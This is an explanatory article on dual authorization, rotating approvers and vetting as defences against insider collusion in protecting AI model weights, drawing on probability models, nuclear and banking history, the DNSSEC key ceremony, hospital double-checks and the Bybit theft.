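# Insider Collusion and Dual Authorization: Rotating Approvers, Vetting and the Limits of Separation of Duties

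## What are dual authorization and separation of duties?

Dual authorization, also called two-person control or the two-person rule, is a security rule that allows a specified action only when two authorized people approve it. Separation of duties is the wider practice of dividing a process among people so that no one person can complete it alone. Banks, casinos, drug manufacturers and nuclear forces rely on one or the other, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes both in Special Publication 800-53, its catalog of security and privacy controls. At companies that develop AI, an obvious thing to protect this way is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that builds on NIST's catalog, lists dual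 authorization for critical operations on the most sensitive models.

### A request to copy model weights

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to copy a model's weights from the cluster that trained it to a second cluster for testing. Details will differ from one company to the next, but under dual authorization the request passes through roughly these steps:

1. The engineer signs in, for instance with a password and a hardware key, and the system verifies who is asking.
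2. The engineer files a request that names the weights, the destination and the reason. This makes the engineer the requester.
3. The system passes the request to a second authorized person, the approver, who checks the reason against what they know of the project and consents or refuses.
4. If the approver consents, the copying service confirms that it has approvals from two different people for exactly this copy, and then makes it.
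5. The system records who asked, who approved, what moved and when. Somebody who had no part in the request reviews the record later.

The engineer who makes the request counts as one of the two people here, because requesting the action also means approving it. A company can also require two approvers besides the requester, so that three people have to agree.

In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish authenticating a person, which means verifying an identity, from authorizing a person, which means granting access to certain information. Signing in authenticates the engineer, but the engineer has no authority to make the copy until the approver consents. The approval step is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "prescript", a rule that people must follow before they get access. In their view, such a rule is useful because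 it lets a person judge whether the access is needed at all.

That judgment is useful only if the approver is qualified to make it. For changes to system components, the NIST text reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* calls for two qualified individuals with the skill to determine whether a change correctly implements what the organization approved. An approver who cannot tell a test cluster from an outside server can sign the engineer's request but can hardly check it.

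Now suppose the engineer wants to sell the weights. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, whether by choice, under pressure or because someone has deceived them. An insider acting alone has to get the approver to accept a false reason. If the approver knows the real purpose and consents anyway, the two are in collusion, meaning that they knowingly cooperate even though the rule relies on their independence. An approver whom the engineer deceives has not colluded, although the weights are still stolen. A single event or influence can also compromise several approvers at once without any agreement among them, as when a criminal gang threatens them all. Engineers call this a common cause.

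Employers can make collusion harder by varying who approves requests and by vetting the people they give access to. The approver pool is everyone entitled to act as approver. Under rotation, the employer changes over time who serves as approver or who works with whom. Under random assignment, the system picks the approver at random after the request arrives, so the requester cannot choose or predict who it will be. Vetting means investigating a person's background and conduct before granting access, and continuous vetting carries on for as long as the person has access. Residual risk is the risk that remains when all these controls work as designed.

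### Joint approval, divided work and split knowledge

The request above is an example of joint approval, in which both people judge the same act. Two other arrangements also stop a person from acting alone, and the terms for all three overlap. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history of the practice written at Sandia National Laboratories, found that bankers say "segregation of duties" and computer administrators say "separation of duties" for what a missile crew would call two-person control. But the arrangements differ in what each person sees, and therefore in what each can catch.

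In a stricter form of joint approval, both people carry out the act. Pedersen describes an experimental system by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in which two administrators separately make the same change to copies of a computer system. The change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked test users to plant a back door, a hidden way into the system, each user built a different one in a different place, and the system detected them all. This is a good result, but the test covered only people working alone. Two administrators who agreed on the same back door would produce matching changes, and Pedersen notes that the system alone offers no protection against them.

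Separation of duties, a method used in accounting, divides a process among several people. In a company that pays by check, one clerk prepares the voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the check. A fraud that runs through the whole process requires all three people. In computing, the Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* recommends that different people handle development, testing and administration, among other functions. Applied to the weights, the method would keep the employee who grants access rights from also reviewing the access records. However, the people in a divided process may never look at the same thing. The clerk who issues the check sees an approved voucher but may not be able to tell whether the goods behind it exist.

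The remaining arrangement is split knowledge, in which each person holds part of a secret and the act requires the whole. A 1973 Sandia report, which Pedersen summarizes, describes resetting the locks on nuclear weapons by having two men each set half of the code. Simple halving is flawed because knowing one half makes the whole code much easier to guess. A six-digit combination has a million possible values, but a person who holds three of the digits has only a thousand left to try.

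### How a threshold scheme works

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, removed this flaw with what he called a threshold scheme, which divides a secret into n pieces. Anyone holding k of the pieces can easily compute the secret, but with only k − 1 pieces, every possible value remains as likely as before. Such schemes are commonly called "k-of-n".

When k = 2, the scheme uses a straight line. The secret is a number on the vertical axis of a graph, and the line crosses the axis there with a random slope. Each holder gets one point on the line. Any two holders can reconstruct the line from their points and read the secret where it crosses the axis. A single holder can't determine the secret, because a line through one point could cross the axis at any value.

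To make all the candidates equally likely, Shamir used remainders after division by a prime number. If the secret is 5, the slope is 3 and the prime is 11, holder number x receives the remainder of 5 + 3x, so the first three holders receive 8, 0 and 3. The first holder's 8 fits a secret of 5 with a slope of 3, a secret of 6 with a slope of 2, and so on through all eleven candidates, so this holder learns nothing about the secret. But when the first and third holders compare their 8 and 3, only a slope of 3 fits both, and the secret must be 5. For larger values of k, the scheme replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

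Physical locks can do the same job, but the number of locks and keys can be very large. Shamir discussed a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but any other scientist can. Two different groups of five cannot share this lock, because together they include at least six scientists, who must be able to open the cabinet. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

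Shamir's own example is a company that signs its checks with a secret digital key. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the key, and the signing device needs any three cards to assemble it. The device destroys its copy after signing. Shamir writes that an unfaithful executive "must have at least two accomplices" to forge a signature. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names and addresses, protects a recovery key for the internet's name system in a similar way. Pedersen reports that ICANN gave pieces to trusted people around the world, and that at least five of them must come together to recover the key.

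A developer could encrypt its weights and divide the decryption key on the same principle. A person with one piece of a two-of-n key could not decrypt anything, whatever permissions their account had. However, the key is whole while the device is using it, so the protection is strongest between uses. The scheme also requires a minimum number of pieces rather than people, and one person can hold several. Shamir proposed giving a company's president three pieces so that the president could sign alone.

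### From bank vaults to computers

Pedersen traced the two-person rule to well before the Cold War, when popular accounts often say it began. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company was carrying gold from London toward Paris in safes with two locks, and it kept the keys off the train. The safes are on record because thieves with help inside the company emptied them. By 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association was advising safe-deposit companies never to keep the key to a box after renting it out, and to have two people present whenever they opened or closed the vault. The committee was thinking mainly of liability, because a company whose staff could open a box alone would have trouble defending itself when a customer claimed that something was missing. By 1914 the National Safe Deposit Company could tell the courts that its boxes opened only with two keys or two combinations,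 one held by the renter and the other by the company.

One of the two keyholders of a safe-deposit box owns what is in it and has no reason to help the company's clerk steal it, an advantage that most later uses of the rule lack. Shamir similarly thought threshold schemes were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". Two engineers on the same team at an AI developer usually don't suspect each other or have conflicting interests, so something else has to make them independent.

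Nuclear weapons made the rule famous. In June 1962 President Kennedy issued a memorandum on permissive action links, the coded locks for nuclear weapons held by NATO members. In an attachment on the purposes of the locks, Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee, listed protection against "an individual psychotic" separately from protection against an organized group that seized the weapons by force. This suggests he did not assume that a safeguard against one person would also work against a group. The US Air Force later required more than the presence of a second person. According to Pedersen, its instructions have required since at least 1993 that each person working on a nuclear weapon hold a reliability certification, know the task, and be able to quickly detect an incorrect or unlawful act.

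In computing, Saltzer and Schroeder made the idea one of their design principles in 1975 under the name "separation of privilege", and credited Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers two years before. They argued that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key, because different people, programs or organizations can hold the keys. Once the keys are separated, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is sufficient to defeat the protection (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005). This claim covers an honest mistake or a stolen password, but not two breaches of trust at once.

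The accountants' version of separation of duties reached computer security in 1987 through David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They compared military security policy, which focused on keeping secrets, with commercial policy, which focused on preventing fraud and error in records, and treated separation of duties as a main defense of those records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a three-day meeting, held that October in response to their paper, that laid the groundwork for a model of information integrity. Weight theft is a breach of secrecy, so a developer that divides duties to prevent it is using a commercial fraud control for what Clark and Wilson would have called a military purpose. This seems reasonable, since the control depends on how many people an act requires and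 not on what the act is. But a developer cannot undo the theft of its weights the way a bank can often reverse a false entry.

### What NIST's definitions cover

Separation of duties is control AC-5 in NIST's catalog. The organization must identify and document which duties need separating and define access rights that support the separation. According to NIST's discussion of the control, it "helps to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". The words "without collusion" limit the claim to misconduct by people acting alone. The qualification seems deliberate, since Missouri's guidance for its state agencies keeps it and Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation Of Duties* has "fraudulent activity without collusion", which appears to be an earlier wording.

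The worked request shows why NIST could hardly have written anything else. If the engineer and the approver both want to steal the weights, the engineer files a request with a plausible reason and the approver consents. The copying service finds two valid approvals from two authorized people and makes the copy. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the transaction looks ordinary in the record. A reviewer may later become suspicious of the destination or the timing, but by then the copy exists. Shamir's scheme has the same property, because any k holders can recover the secret, even if all of them are thieves. Raising k means that more people must conspire, but it does not rule out a conspiracy.

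Dual authorization has its own entry, AC-3(2), an enhancement to the control on enforcing access. The control statement requires two approvals for whatever commands or actions the organization lists, so it doesn't protect against actions left off the list. In the discussion, NIST claims only that dual authorization "reduces risk related to insider threats", and asks organizations to weigh the danger of delay where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The discussion gives one measure against collusion, which the control statement does not require: "To reduce the risk of collusion, organizations consider rotating dual authorization duties." NIST does not specify how often the duties should rotate or among how many people, and does not estimate how much rotation would help.

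## How much risk does a second approver remove?

NIST does not estimate how much dual authorization lowers the risk from insiders, but a short probability model shows what such an estimate would depend on. In this model, an employee is corrupt if they would help steal the weights given the chance, and p is the probability that any one employee is corrupt. Suppose that p is 1%. This and all later values of p are illustrative. Evidence of how often insiders actually collude has to come from case records.

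### Two independent people

If each person has a probability p of being corrupt, an engineer who can copy the weights alone poses a risk of p. Under dual authorization, the approver has to be corrupt too. If the two people are independent, meaning that knowing whether one is corrupt gives no information about the other, the chance that both are corrupt is p². At p = 1%, the second person cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a 99% reduction.

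Requiring a second approver cuts the risk by a factor of 1/p, where p is the chance that any one person is corrupt. The proportional reduction is therefore largest where people are already trustworthy. The risk falls a thousandfold if p is 0.1%, but only twentyfold if p is 5%. If the engineer is already corrupt, the weights are still safe as long as the approver is honest, which is 99% likely when p is 1%.

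The model overestimates the risk in one respect, because it counts every corrupt pair as a theft. Two corrupt employees may never find out about each other, or may want different things. The model also underestimates the risk by treating p as a fixed property of each person. A corrupt engineer can befriend, bribe or threaten the approver, in which case the approver's honesty depends on the engineer's.

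### What correlation does to the estimate

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when two people are independent and 1 when they are always alike. To see how r enters the calculation, imagine that the approver simply copies the engineer's character with probability r, and otherwise has a character of their own. Both are corrupt if the engineer is corrupt and the approver copies, which has probability r·p. Both are also corrupt if the approver doesn't copy and the two happen to be corrupt separately, which has probability (1 − r)·p². Adding the two gives

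P(both corrupt) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

At p = 1% and r = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is 9.9 in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, roughly eleven times the risk if the two people were independent. A single approver would leave a risk of 100 in 10,000, so the second is still well worth having, but reduces the risk by a factor of about nine rather than a hundred. Even a correlation of 0.01, negligible for most purposes, doubles the risk compared with independence.

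Correlation also makes hiring more honest people less useful. If employees are independent, halving p cuts a pair's risk by three quarters. At r = 0.1, halving p from 1% to 0.5% only cuts it from about 11 in 10,000 to about 5, because the larger term is proportional to p, not p². However small p becomes, a corrupt engineer's approver is corrupt with a probability of at least r. An employer whose staff are already very honest would therefore gain more from reducing r than from reducing p further.

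Friendship is one source of correlation. An engineer knows which friends are in debt or angry with the company, and can suggest collusion to them at little risk. A shared recruiter is another source. A criminal group or intelligence service that already pays one employee has reason to recruit a second, and the first can suggest whom to approach.

A shared grievance can have the same effect even if the two employees never communicate. Suppose that p is 0.5% in nine years out of ten but rises to 5.5% in the tenth, after a bitter round of layoffs. The average is still 1%, and within any given year each employee decides alone. But the chance that both members of a pair are corrupt, averaged over the ten years, is 3.25 in 10,000, more than three times the independent figure. The layoff year contributes over 90% of that average.

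An employer can't expect to learn r from its own history. A company with 100 separate pairs would expect 0.01 corrupt pairs if r were 0 and 0.11 if r were 0.1, so in either case it would most likely see none. A record without collusion is therefore very weak evidence that approvers are independent. A claim of independence has to rest on who the approvers are and how they got the job.

### When the requester chooses the approver

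This assumes that the requester must use one particular approver. Many approval systems accept consent from anyone in the pool, so a corrupt requester who faces 20 approvers needs only one of them to be corrupt. The chance that all 20 are honest is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one accomplice, compared with 1% for a fixed approver. Free choice therefore makes the rule about 18 times as likely to fail against a corrupt requester, even when the approvers are independent of one another and as honest as before.

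The 18% is an upper limit because it assumes that the requester can tell who is corrupt or can safely ask everyone. In practice, an honest approver may report the requester. If the requester approaches the approvers one at a time and each honest approver has a 50% chance of reporting the approach, the requester finds an accomplice before being reported only about 2% of the time and is reported first about 98% of the time. If each honest approver has only a 10% chance of reporting, the requester succeeds about 8% of the time.

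The damage from letting requesters choose their approver depends heavily on whether colleagues speak up, and also on how much the requester already knows. Someone who has worked with the same 20 people for years may not need to ask around. Under random assignment, the chance of a corrupt approver returns to 1%, provided the requester cannot ask for another draw.

### Larger pools and higher thresholds

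A company that works at night and on holidays needs more than a handful of approvers, but each one it adds is another possible accomplice. A two-of-n arrangement becomes vulnerable when at least two of the n people are corrupt. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance that both members are corrupt, so the chance that the group has at least two corrupt members is about 0.1%. In a group of 20, which contains 190 pairs, that chance rises to 1.7%.

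Requiring three people instead of two brings the chance for the group of 20 back down to 0.1%, offsetting the risk the company added by expanding the group from 5. With a group of 5 and a threshold of three, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000.

These results depend heavily on p. The table gives the chance that the stated number of people are corrupt, assuming independence except where it gives a correlation.

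| Illustrative p | Both of a given pair | Both of a given pair, r = 0.1 | At least one of 20 | At least two of 20 | At least three of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% | 64% | 26% | 7.5% |

If a company sets its threshold at three of 20 because it believes p is 1%, but p is really 5%, it faces about 75 times the risk it planned for. Choosing the threshold very precisely makes little sense when nobody knows p to within a factor of five.

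Higher thresholds also do little against a common cause. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single event, such as pressure from a corrupt executive, compromises the entire group of 20. Ignoring that chance, raising the threshold from three to four would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.004%. Including it, the same change cuts the risk from 0.2% to slightly over 0.1%, and no threshold can bring it below 0.1%.

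### Can more people make security worse?

The model assumes that adding a person leaves everybody else's behavior unchanged. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, questioned this assumption for the guards at nuclear facilities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts were urging Congress to pay for more guards, and Sagan warned that doing so could backfire. He gave three reasons:

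- **Common-mode error.** An extra component can introduce a fault that brings down all the others. An aircraft with four engines is less likely than one with two to lose all its power, but it is more likely to have an engine fire that destroys the plane. In a guard force, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who works for the attackers.
- **Social shirking.** People make less effort when they believe that somebody else will do the job.
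- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel safer take on more risk, for instance by running more dangerous facilities.

The analogy with approvers is imperfect because every new guard gets access to the plant, whereas requiring one more approval for each copy of the weights does not in itself give anyone new access. Common-mode error is therefore mainly an argument against large approver pools. Shirking is the bigger worry when the number of required approvals goes up, because each approver can assume the others have checked the request. A developer might also overcompensate by keeping its weights on more clusters, or letting more people ask for copies, because dual authorization makes this feel safe.

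*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, restates Sagan's simple model of shirking. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard has an independent chance of stopping the attack, two guards at 60% are together 84% effective. Three are slightly less effective than two, five are only 56% effective, and six are useless. In this model, adding a second guard raises effectiveness by 9 percentage points, compared with about 19 if neither guard shirked.

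Bunn objected that the collapse at six guards comes from Sagan subtracting 15 points for each added guard. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the total climbs to about 92% at five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards. Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that effectiveness falls to zero after a handful of guards. This inference is reasonable, but Sagan's point was that such people might be mistaken.

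Bunn also argued that although a larger force is more likely to include an insider, it may have enough people to put two on every critical task, which a small force often cannot do. According to Bunn, Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule. An AI developer with only two or three qualified approvers would have the same problem as a small force, because it would have to suspend the rule whenever someone was ill or let the same people approve each other's requests indefinitely.

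Bunn strengthened Sagan's case on other points. He noted that a plant hiring in a hurry may weaken its background checks, which raises the chance that a new guard is an insider. Interviews with guards and other sources gave some evidence that US plants were already weakening checks this way after 2001. In the probability model, expanding the pool quickly can increase p as well as n.

Neither Sagan nor Bunn could say how strong these effects are, because no public data existed. Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear plants already had to stage, by comparing how guard forces of different sizes performed. An AI developer could run a similar test by filing false requests and counting how many its approvers refuse, first with one approver and then with two. This would measure shirking, but it would not detect approvers who check strangers' requests carefully and still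 collude with friends.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation, and the results supported two of them. The conference version starts with a country that has 8 guards and needs 10. Managers take about six months to notice the shortfall and another three to hire more guards. If nothing else happens, security reaches the desired level.

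Common-mode error made the simulated system backfire. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers can properly supervise 10 guards and that infiltration becomes easier beyond that number. With 10 guards, each has a 0.05% chance of being an infiltrator. When the force is 20% larger, the chance is 1%. Security improved at first but fell again before it reached its target. The managers responded by hiring still more guards, which made the infiltration worse.

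Shirking alone only wasted money. In Ghaffarzadegan's settings, 12 guards have less combined power than 10, because each becomes 30% less effective, but 20 guards have more than either, so a manager who keeps hiring eventually increases their combined power. This result assumes that effectiveness never falls below 55%. Ghaffarzadegan acknowledges that the overall pattern holds only if effectiveness levels off above zero, which it does not do in Sagan's version. Combined with common-mode error, shirking did make security worse, because managers hired more people to compensate and let in more infiltrators.

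Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire either. Over the first four years it softened the effect of infiltration, because managers used their dangerous facilities less once they noticed that security was declining. But in longer runs, managers kept adding facilities until the guards were spread so thinly that common-mode error could make security fail, no matter how weak the attackers had been at the start.

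Ghaffarzadegan chose the simulation's numbers, so it can show that Sagan's mechanisms are coherent but not how strong they are at a real site. Its most useful result for approvers is probably that security returned to the desired level and stayed there when the simulated managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards along with the number of guards. A developer that enlarges its approver pool from 5 to 20 should therefore expect to vet and supervise four times as many people, and if it can't, the smaller pool may be safer.

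### The estimate for the internet's root key

The designers of the safeguards for the internet's DNSSEC root key tried to estimate the risk of collusion. DNSSEC lets computers check whether answers from the internet's name system are authentic. Several times a year, officials and outside volunteers meet in a secure room to use the key in a scripted ceremony. Guðmundsson, an engineering manager at Cloudflare who served as one of the volunteers, wrote that the division of roles leaves "less than a 1:1,000,000 chance" of conspirators compromising the key, assuming that 5% of participants are dishonest, a figure he said is formally in the specification. Kolkman (2015), in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, quotes the estimate but not the calculation behind it.

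The number of people in each role makes it possible to attempt the calculation. Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb (2010), in *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide*, describe two sites. Conspirators who wanted to use the key at one of them without breaking any locks would need at least:

1. one of two ceremony administrators, who hold a common key to the deposit boxes;
2. one of two internal witnesses, because nobody may be in the secure rooms alone;
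3. one of two people who know the combination of the safe with the signing device;
4. one of two other people who know the combination of the safe with the deposit boxes;
5. three of seven crypto officers, the outside volunteers, whose smart cards in those boxes activate the device.

If each person has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one of two people is dishonest is 9.75%. The chance that this is true of all four staff roles at once is 0.0975 to the fourth power, or about 0.009%. The chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying these last two probabilities gives 3.4 in 10 million for one site, so at most 7 in 10 million for the two sites combined. The estimate Guðmundsson reports is therefore correct if each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's.

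That condition is doubtful for the staff, because the people in the first four roles all work for ICANN, the organization that runs the ceremony, and share its managers and hiring process. Suppose a single cause corrupts all four roles together, again with a probability of 5%. The chance of a successful conspiracy at one site becomes 1.9 in 10,000, about 550 times the figure for roles corrupted independently. It would stay below one in a million only if the probability of such a cause were below about 1 in 3,800.

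The crypto officers have a stronger claim to independence. When ICANN (2010) selected the first volunteers, it excluded anyone affiliated with ICANN, the US Department of Commerce or VeriSign, the company that prepares the data for signing. PTI now operates the key under contract from ICANN, and its current *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from "organizationally separate parties".

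These rules prevent the officers from sharing an employer, but the officers still work in the same profession. ICANN's *Trusted Community Representatives* (2010) sought recognized members of the technical community around the name system, who may well know one another. If the correlation between any two officers were 0.1, the chance of at least three dishonest ones would rise from 0.38% to about 2.4% under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for groups whose members are all equally correlated. The overall risk at one site would then be about 2 in a million, twice the stated limit, even if all the staff were independent.

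ICANN staff could also bypass the crypto officers. The signing device and the smart cards are kept in the same building so that the key remains available in an emergency, and Kolkman explains that staff could open the safe, drill into the deposit boxes and use the cards themselves. The cards have a PIN, but PTI sets the same one for all of them and prints it in its public policy. If the staff in the first four roles are enough, the chance of a conspiracy at one site is about 1 in 11,000 at a 5% dishonesty rate, or about 90 times the stated limit, even if each person's dishonesty is fully independent of the others'.

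The designers accepted this route because they expected somebody to notice if the staff used it. Kolkman's job at the ceremony included checking the deposit boxes for signs of force and the sealed bags for tampering. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore best understood as an estimate of the risk of secret misuse, while the officers' inspections protect against open misuse. Those inspections would be much less useful for model weights than for a signing key, because an operator can replace a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but a developer cannot undo the theft of weights.

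## When does the rule fail without collusion?

The estimate for the root key covers only conspiracies. Dual authorization can also fail when only one person intends harm, and that person may not work for the company. An approver may consent without checking the request, after checking it against false information, or under threat. Some people can also carry out the protected act without asking an approver.

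### Approval without checking

In the probability model, a corrupt engineer needs a corrupt approver. An honest approver who doesn't read the request serves just as well. Suppose that honest approvers consent to a fraction q of requests without checking them, and catch every false request they do check. The chance that an engineer is corrupt and gets approval is then

P(corrupt request approved) = p² + q·p(1 − p).

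This is the formula for a correlated pair with q in place of r. At p = 1%, approvers who skip one check in ten leave a risk of about 11 in 10,000, the same as for a pair with a correlation of 0.1. If they skip half their checks, the risk is about 50 in 10,000, half the risk the engineer would pose alone.

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them, so hospitals have measured how carefully people check each other's work. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the drug and dose with the patient's chart without hearing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, such as the name of the drug, and the second may then see what they expect.

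At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy demanded an independent check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses made one for only 36 of them, or 1%. They made a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the rest. The second nurse made no measurable difference, with about 72 errors per 100 doses after a double-check and 71 without. (The count includes any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of the errors were minor.)

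The double-check was optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses double-checked about a quarter of them. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 37 without one. This is not a clean comparison because the nurses decided which doses to check, but people may well check better when they have a reason to doubt.

The Sydney observers saw too few independent checks to judge whether they work. A randomized trial published in 2026 tested them. In two-hour simulations with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked drugs sometimes alone and sometimes independently in pairs. Pairs caught 78% of the errors, compared with 66% for nurses working alone. The gain came from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63% alone to 83% in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.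 They also caught more errors alone than when they were the first to check in a pair, which looks like the shirking that Sagan feared among guards.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found that pairs required to double-check did better in a simulation, but 14 of the 21 still missed a planted error, compared with 20 of the 22 pairs not required to. The evidence from real wards is weaker. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates or harm, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

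A double-check can miss a mistake even when it covers the step where the mistake was made. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff could still have corrected when the double-check began, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses reviewed the incorrect step together and did not recognize the error.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined why nurses skip or rush the second check. Common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw no point in rechecking a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver who has seen a hundred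 legitimate requests from the same engineer may reason the same way.

These studies concern honest mistakes, so they probably overstate how useful a second person would be against theft. A nurse who primes a colleague still wants the dose to be right, whereas a corrupt engineer would prime the approver on purpose. An ordinary request form makes this easy because the engineer supplies both the destination and the reason. The check would be more independent if the approver looked up the destination and the project's plans in records that the engineer cannot edit, and only then read the engineer's explanation.

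Hospitals have tried remedies such as reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record who checked what. Zhao and colleagues found that these improved adherence, but only four of their 14 studies tested a remedy, and the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. They recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and giving staff enough time to do them. The wording of the instructions may matter too. In one test of checklists, an explicit instruction to check the patient's identity raised detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points. For model weights, the instruction "compare the destination with the list of company clusters" would probably work better than "review carefully".

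### Approvers who see false information

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, puts the loss at $1.46 billion. Bybit kept the cryptocurrency in a wallet that required at least three authorized signers to approve each transfer. The thieves obtained the approvals without recruiting any of the signers.

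Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack. Bybit's signers reviewed transfers on a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers, whom investigators identified as the North Korean group Lazarus, compromised the computer of one of the supplier's developers and altered the page's code. The page still worked normally for other customers. When Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine internal transfer, the altered code swapped in a different instruction for them to sign, which handed control of the wallet to the attackers. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the page still displayed the intended destination.

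Each approval came from an authorized person, but the signers all relied on the same page, so a single compromise affected them all. This is a common-cause failure, and a rule requiring five signatures would have had the same weakness if all five people trusted that page.

The signers had another chance to notice, because a signing device can display the instruction it is about to sign. But Rivas and colleagues found that the relevant details would not have been easy to read. Bybit had also approved a superficially similar instruction the month before. Rivas and colleagues concluded that the signers approved without carefully checking the contents. This is partly the inattention seen in hospitals, but a string of code is also hard to check carefully.

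Additional signers help against deception only if each has a real chance of detecting it. If three signers each independently have a 5% chance of noticing the substitution on their own device, the chance that at least one notices is about 14%. If a clearer display raises each signer's chance to 50%, the combined chance rises to 88%. One refusal is enough to stop the transfer when the rule requires all three signatures and nobody can ask a replacement to sign.

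Rivas and colleagues recommend signing devices that show instructions in readable form, and a simpler wallet that can make only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) proposes a second verification on a separate secure computer, with signers comparing the result byte by byte with their device's display. This would remove the dependence on one page, but people tend to stop doing such tedious comparisons properly. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that automatically checks each transaction against a fixed policy, which seems more likely to keep working in routine use.

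An engineer's request to copy weights could fail in the same way if malware made the approver's screen show a test cluster while the copying service received an outside address. To prevent this, the service would have to show the approver the actual destination on a device that the request page does not control. It could also refuse any destination missing from an approved list, even if both people had agreed to it.

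### Approvers under threat

Pedersen describes how a gang forced two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast to help rob it. On the night of December 19, 2004, armed men took one official's family hostage at home and abducted the wife of the second official, his supervisor. The next day both men went to work as instructed. They held keys to the vault, and that evening, after their colleagues had left, they helped the gang remove £26.5 million in banknotes.

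Pedersen does not say whether the vault required both keys, but the gang evidently thought it needed both men. The second keyholder made the crime harder, since the gang had to control two households at once. But the crime was still far more likely than two independent acts of dishonesty, because a gang able to seize one family may be able to seize another. In the Brink's-Mat robbery of 1983, robbers had already coerced two guards who held separate parts of a vault combination.

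Afterwards it can be hard to tell a coerced employee from a willing one. Police charged one of the two Northern Bank officials with the robbery. According to IrishCentral's *Northern Bank trial collapses*, prosecutors claimed he had manipulated the work rota so that he and his supervisor would be on duty that day. Their rota evidence did not hold up at trial in 2008, and the judge found him not guilty. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast* quotes the judge as calling the decision to drop the case "fully justified and proper". An approver who expects such suspicion has a reason to keep quiet about a threat, so an employer that wants early reports needs to promise support to people who make them.

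Threats can also work on colleagues whom the gang never approaches. In February 2009 a gang in Dublin took a Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend and two others hostage and sent him to work with a photograph of them being held at gunpoint. His colleagues saw the photograph and helped him take out €7.6 million. The police heard about it only after the cash had left the building, and Ireland's justice minister criticized the bank because, under the established procedure, staff should have called them before then.

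A duress procedure is a prearranged way of handling such a threat. An approver might have a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently alerts a security team. Another option is a compulsory delay between approval and copying, during which a person in another city can cancel the copy. Nobody on site must be able to shorten the delay, because otherwise the gang will demand that they do so, and the hostages will be in more danger. Criminals also have less reason to take hostages if they know in advance that threatening the approvers will not speed up the copy.

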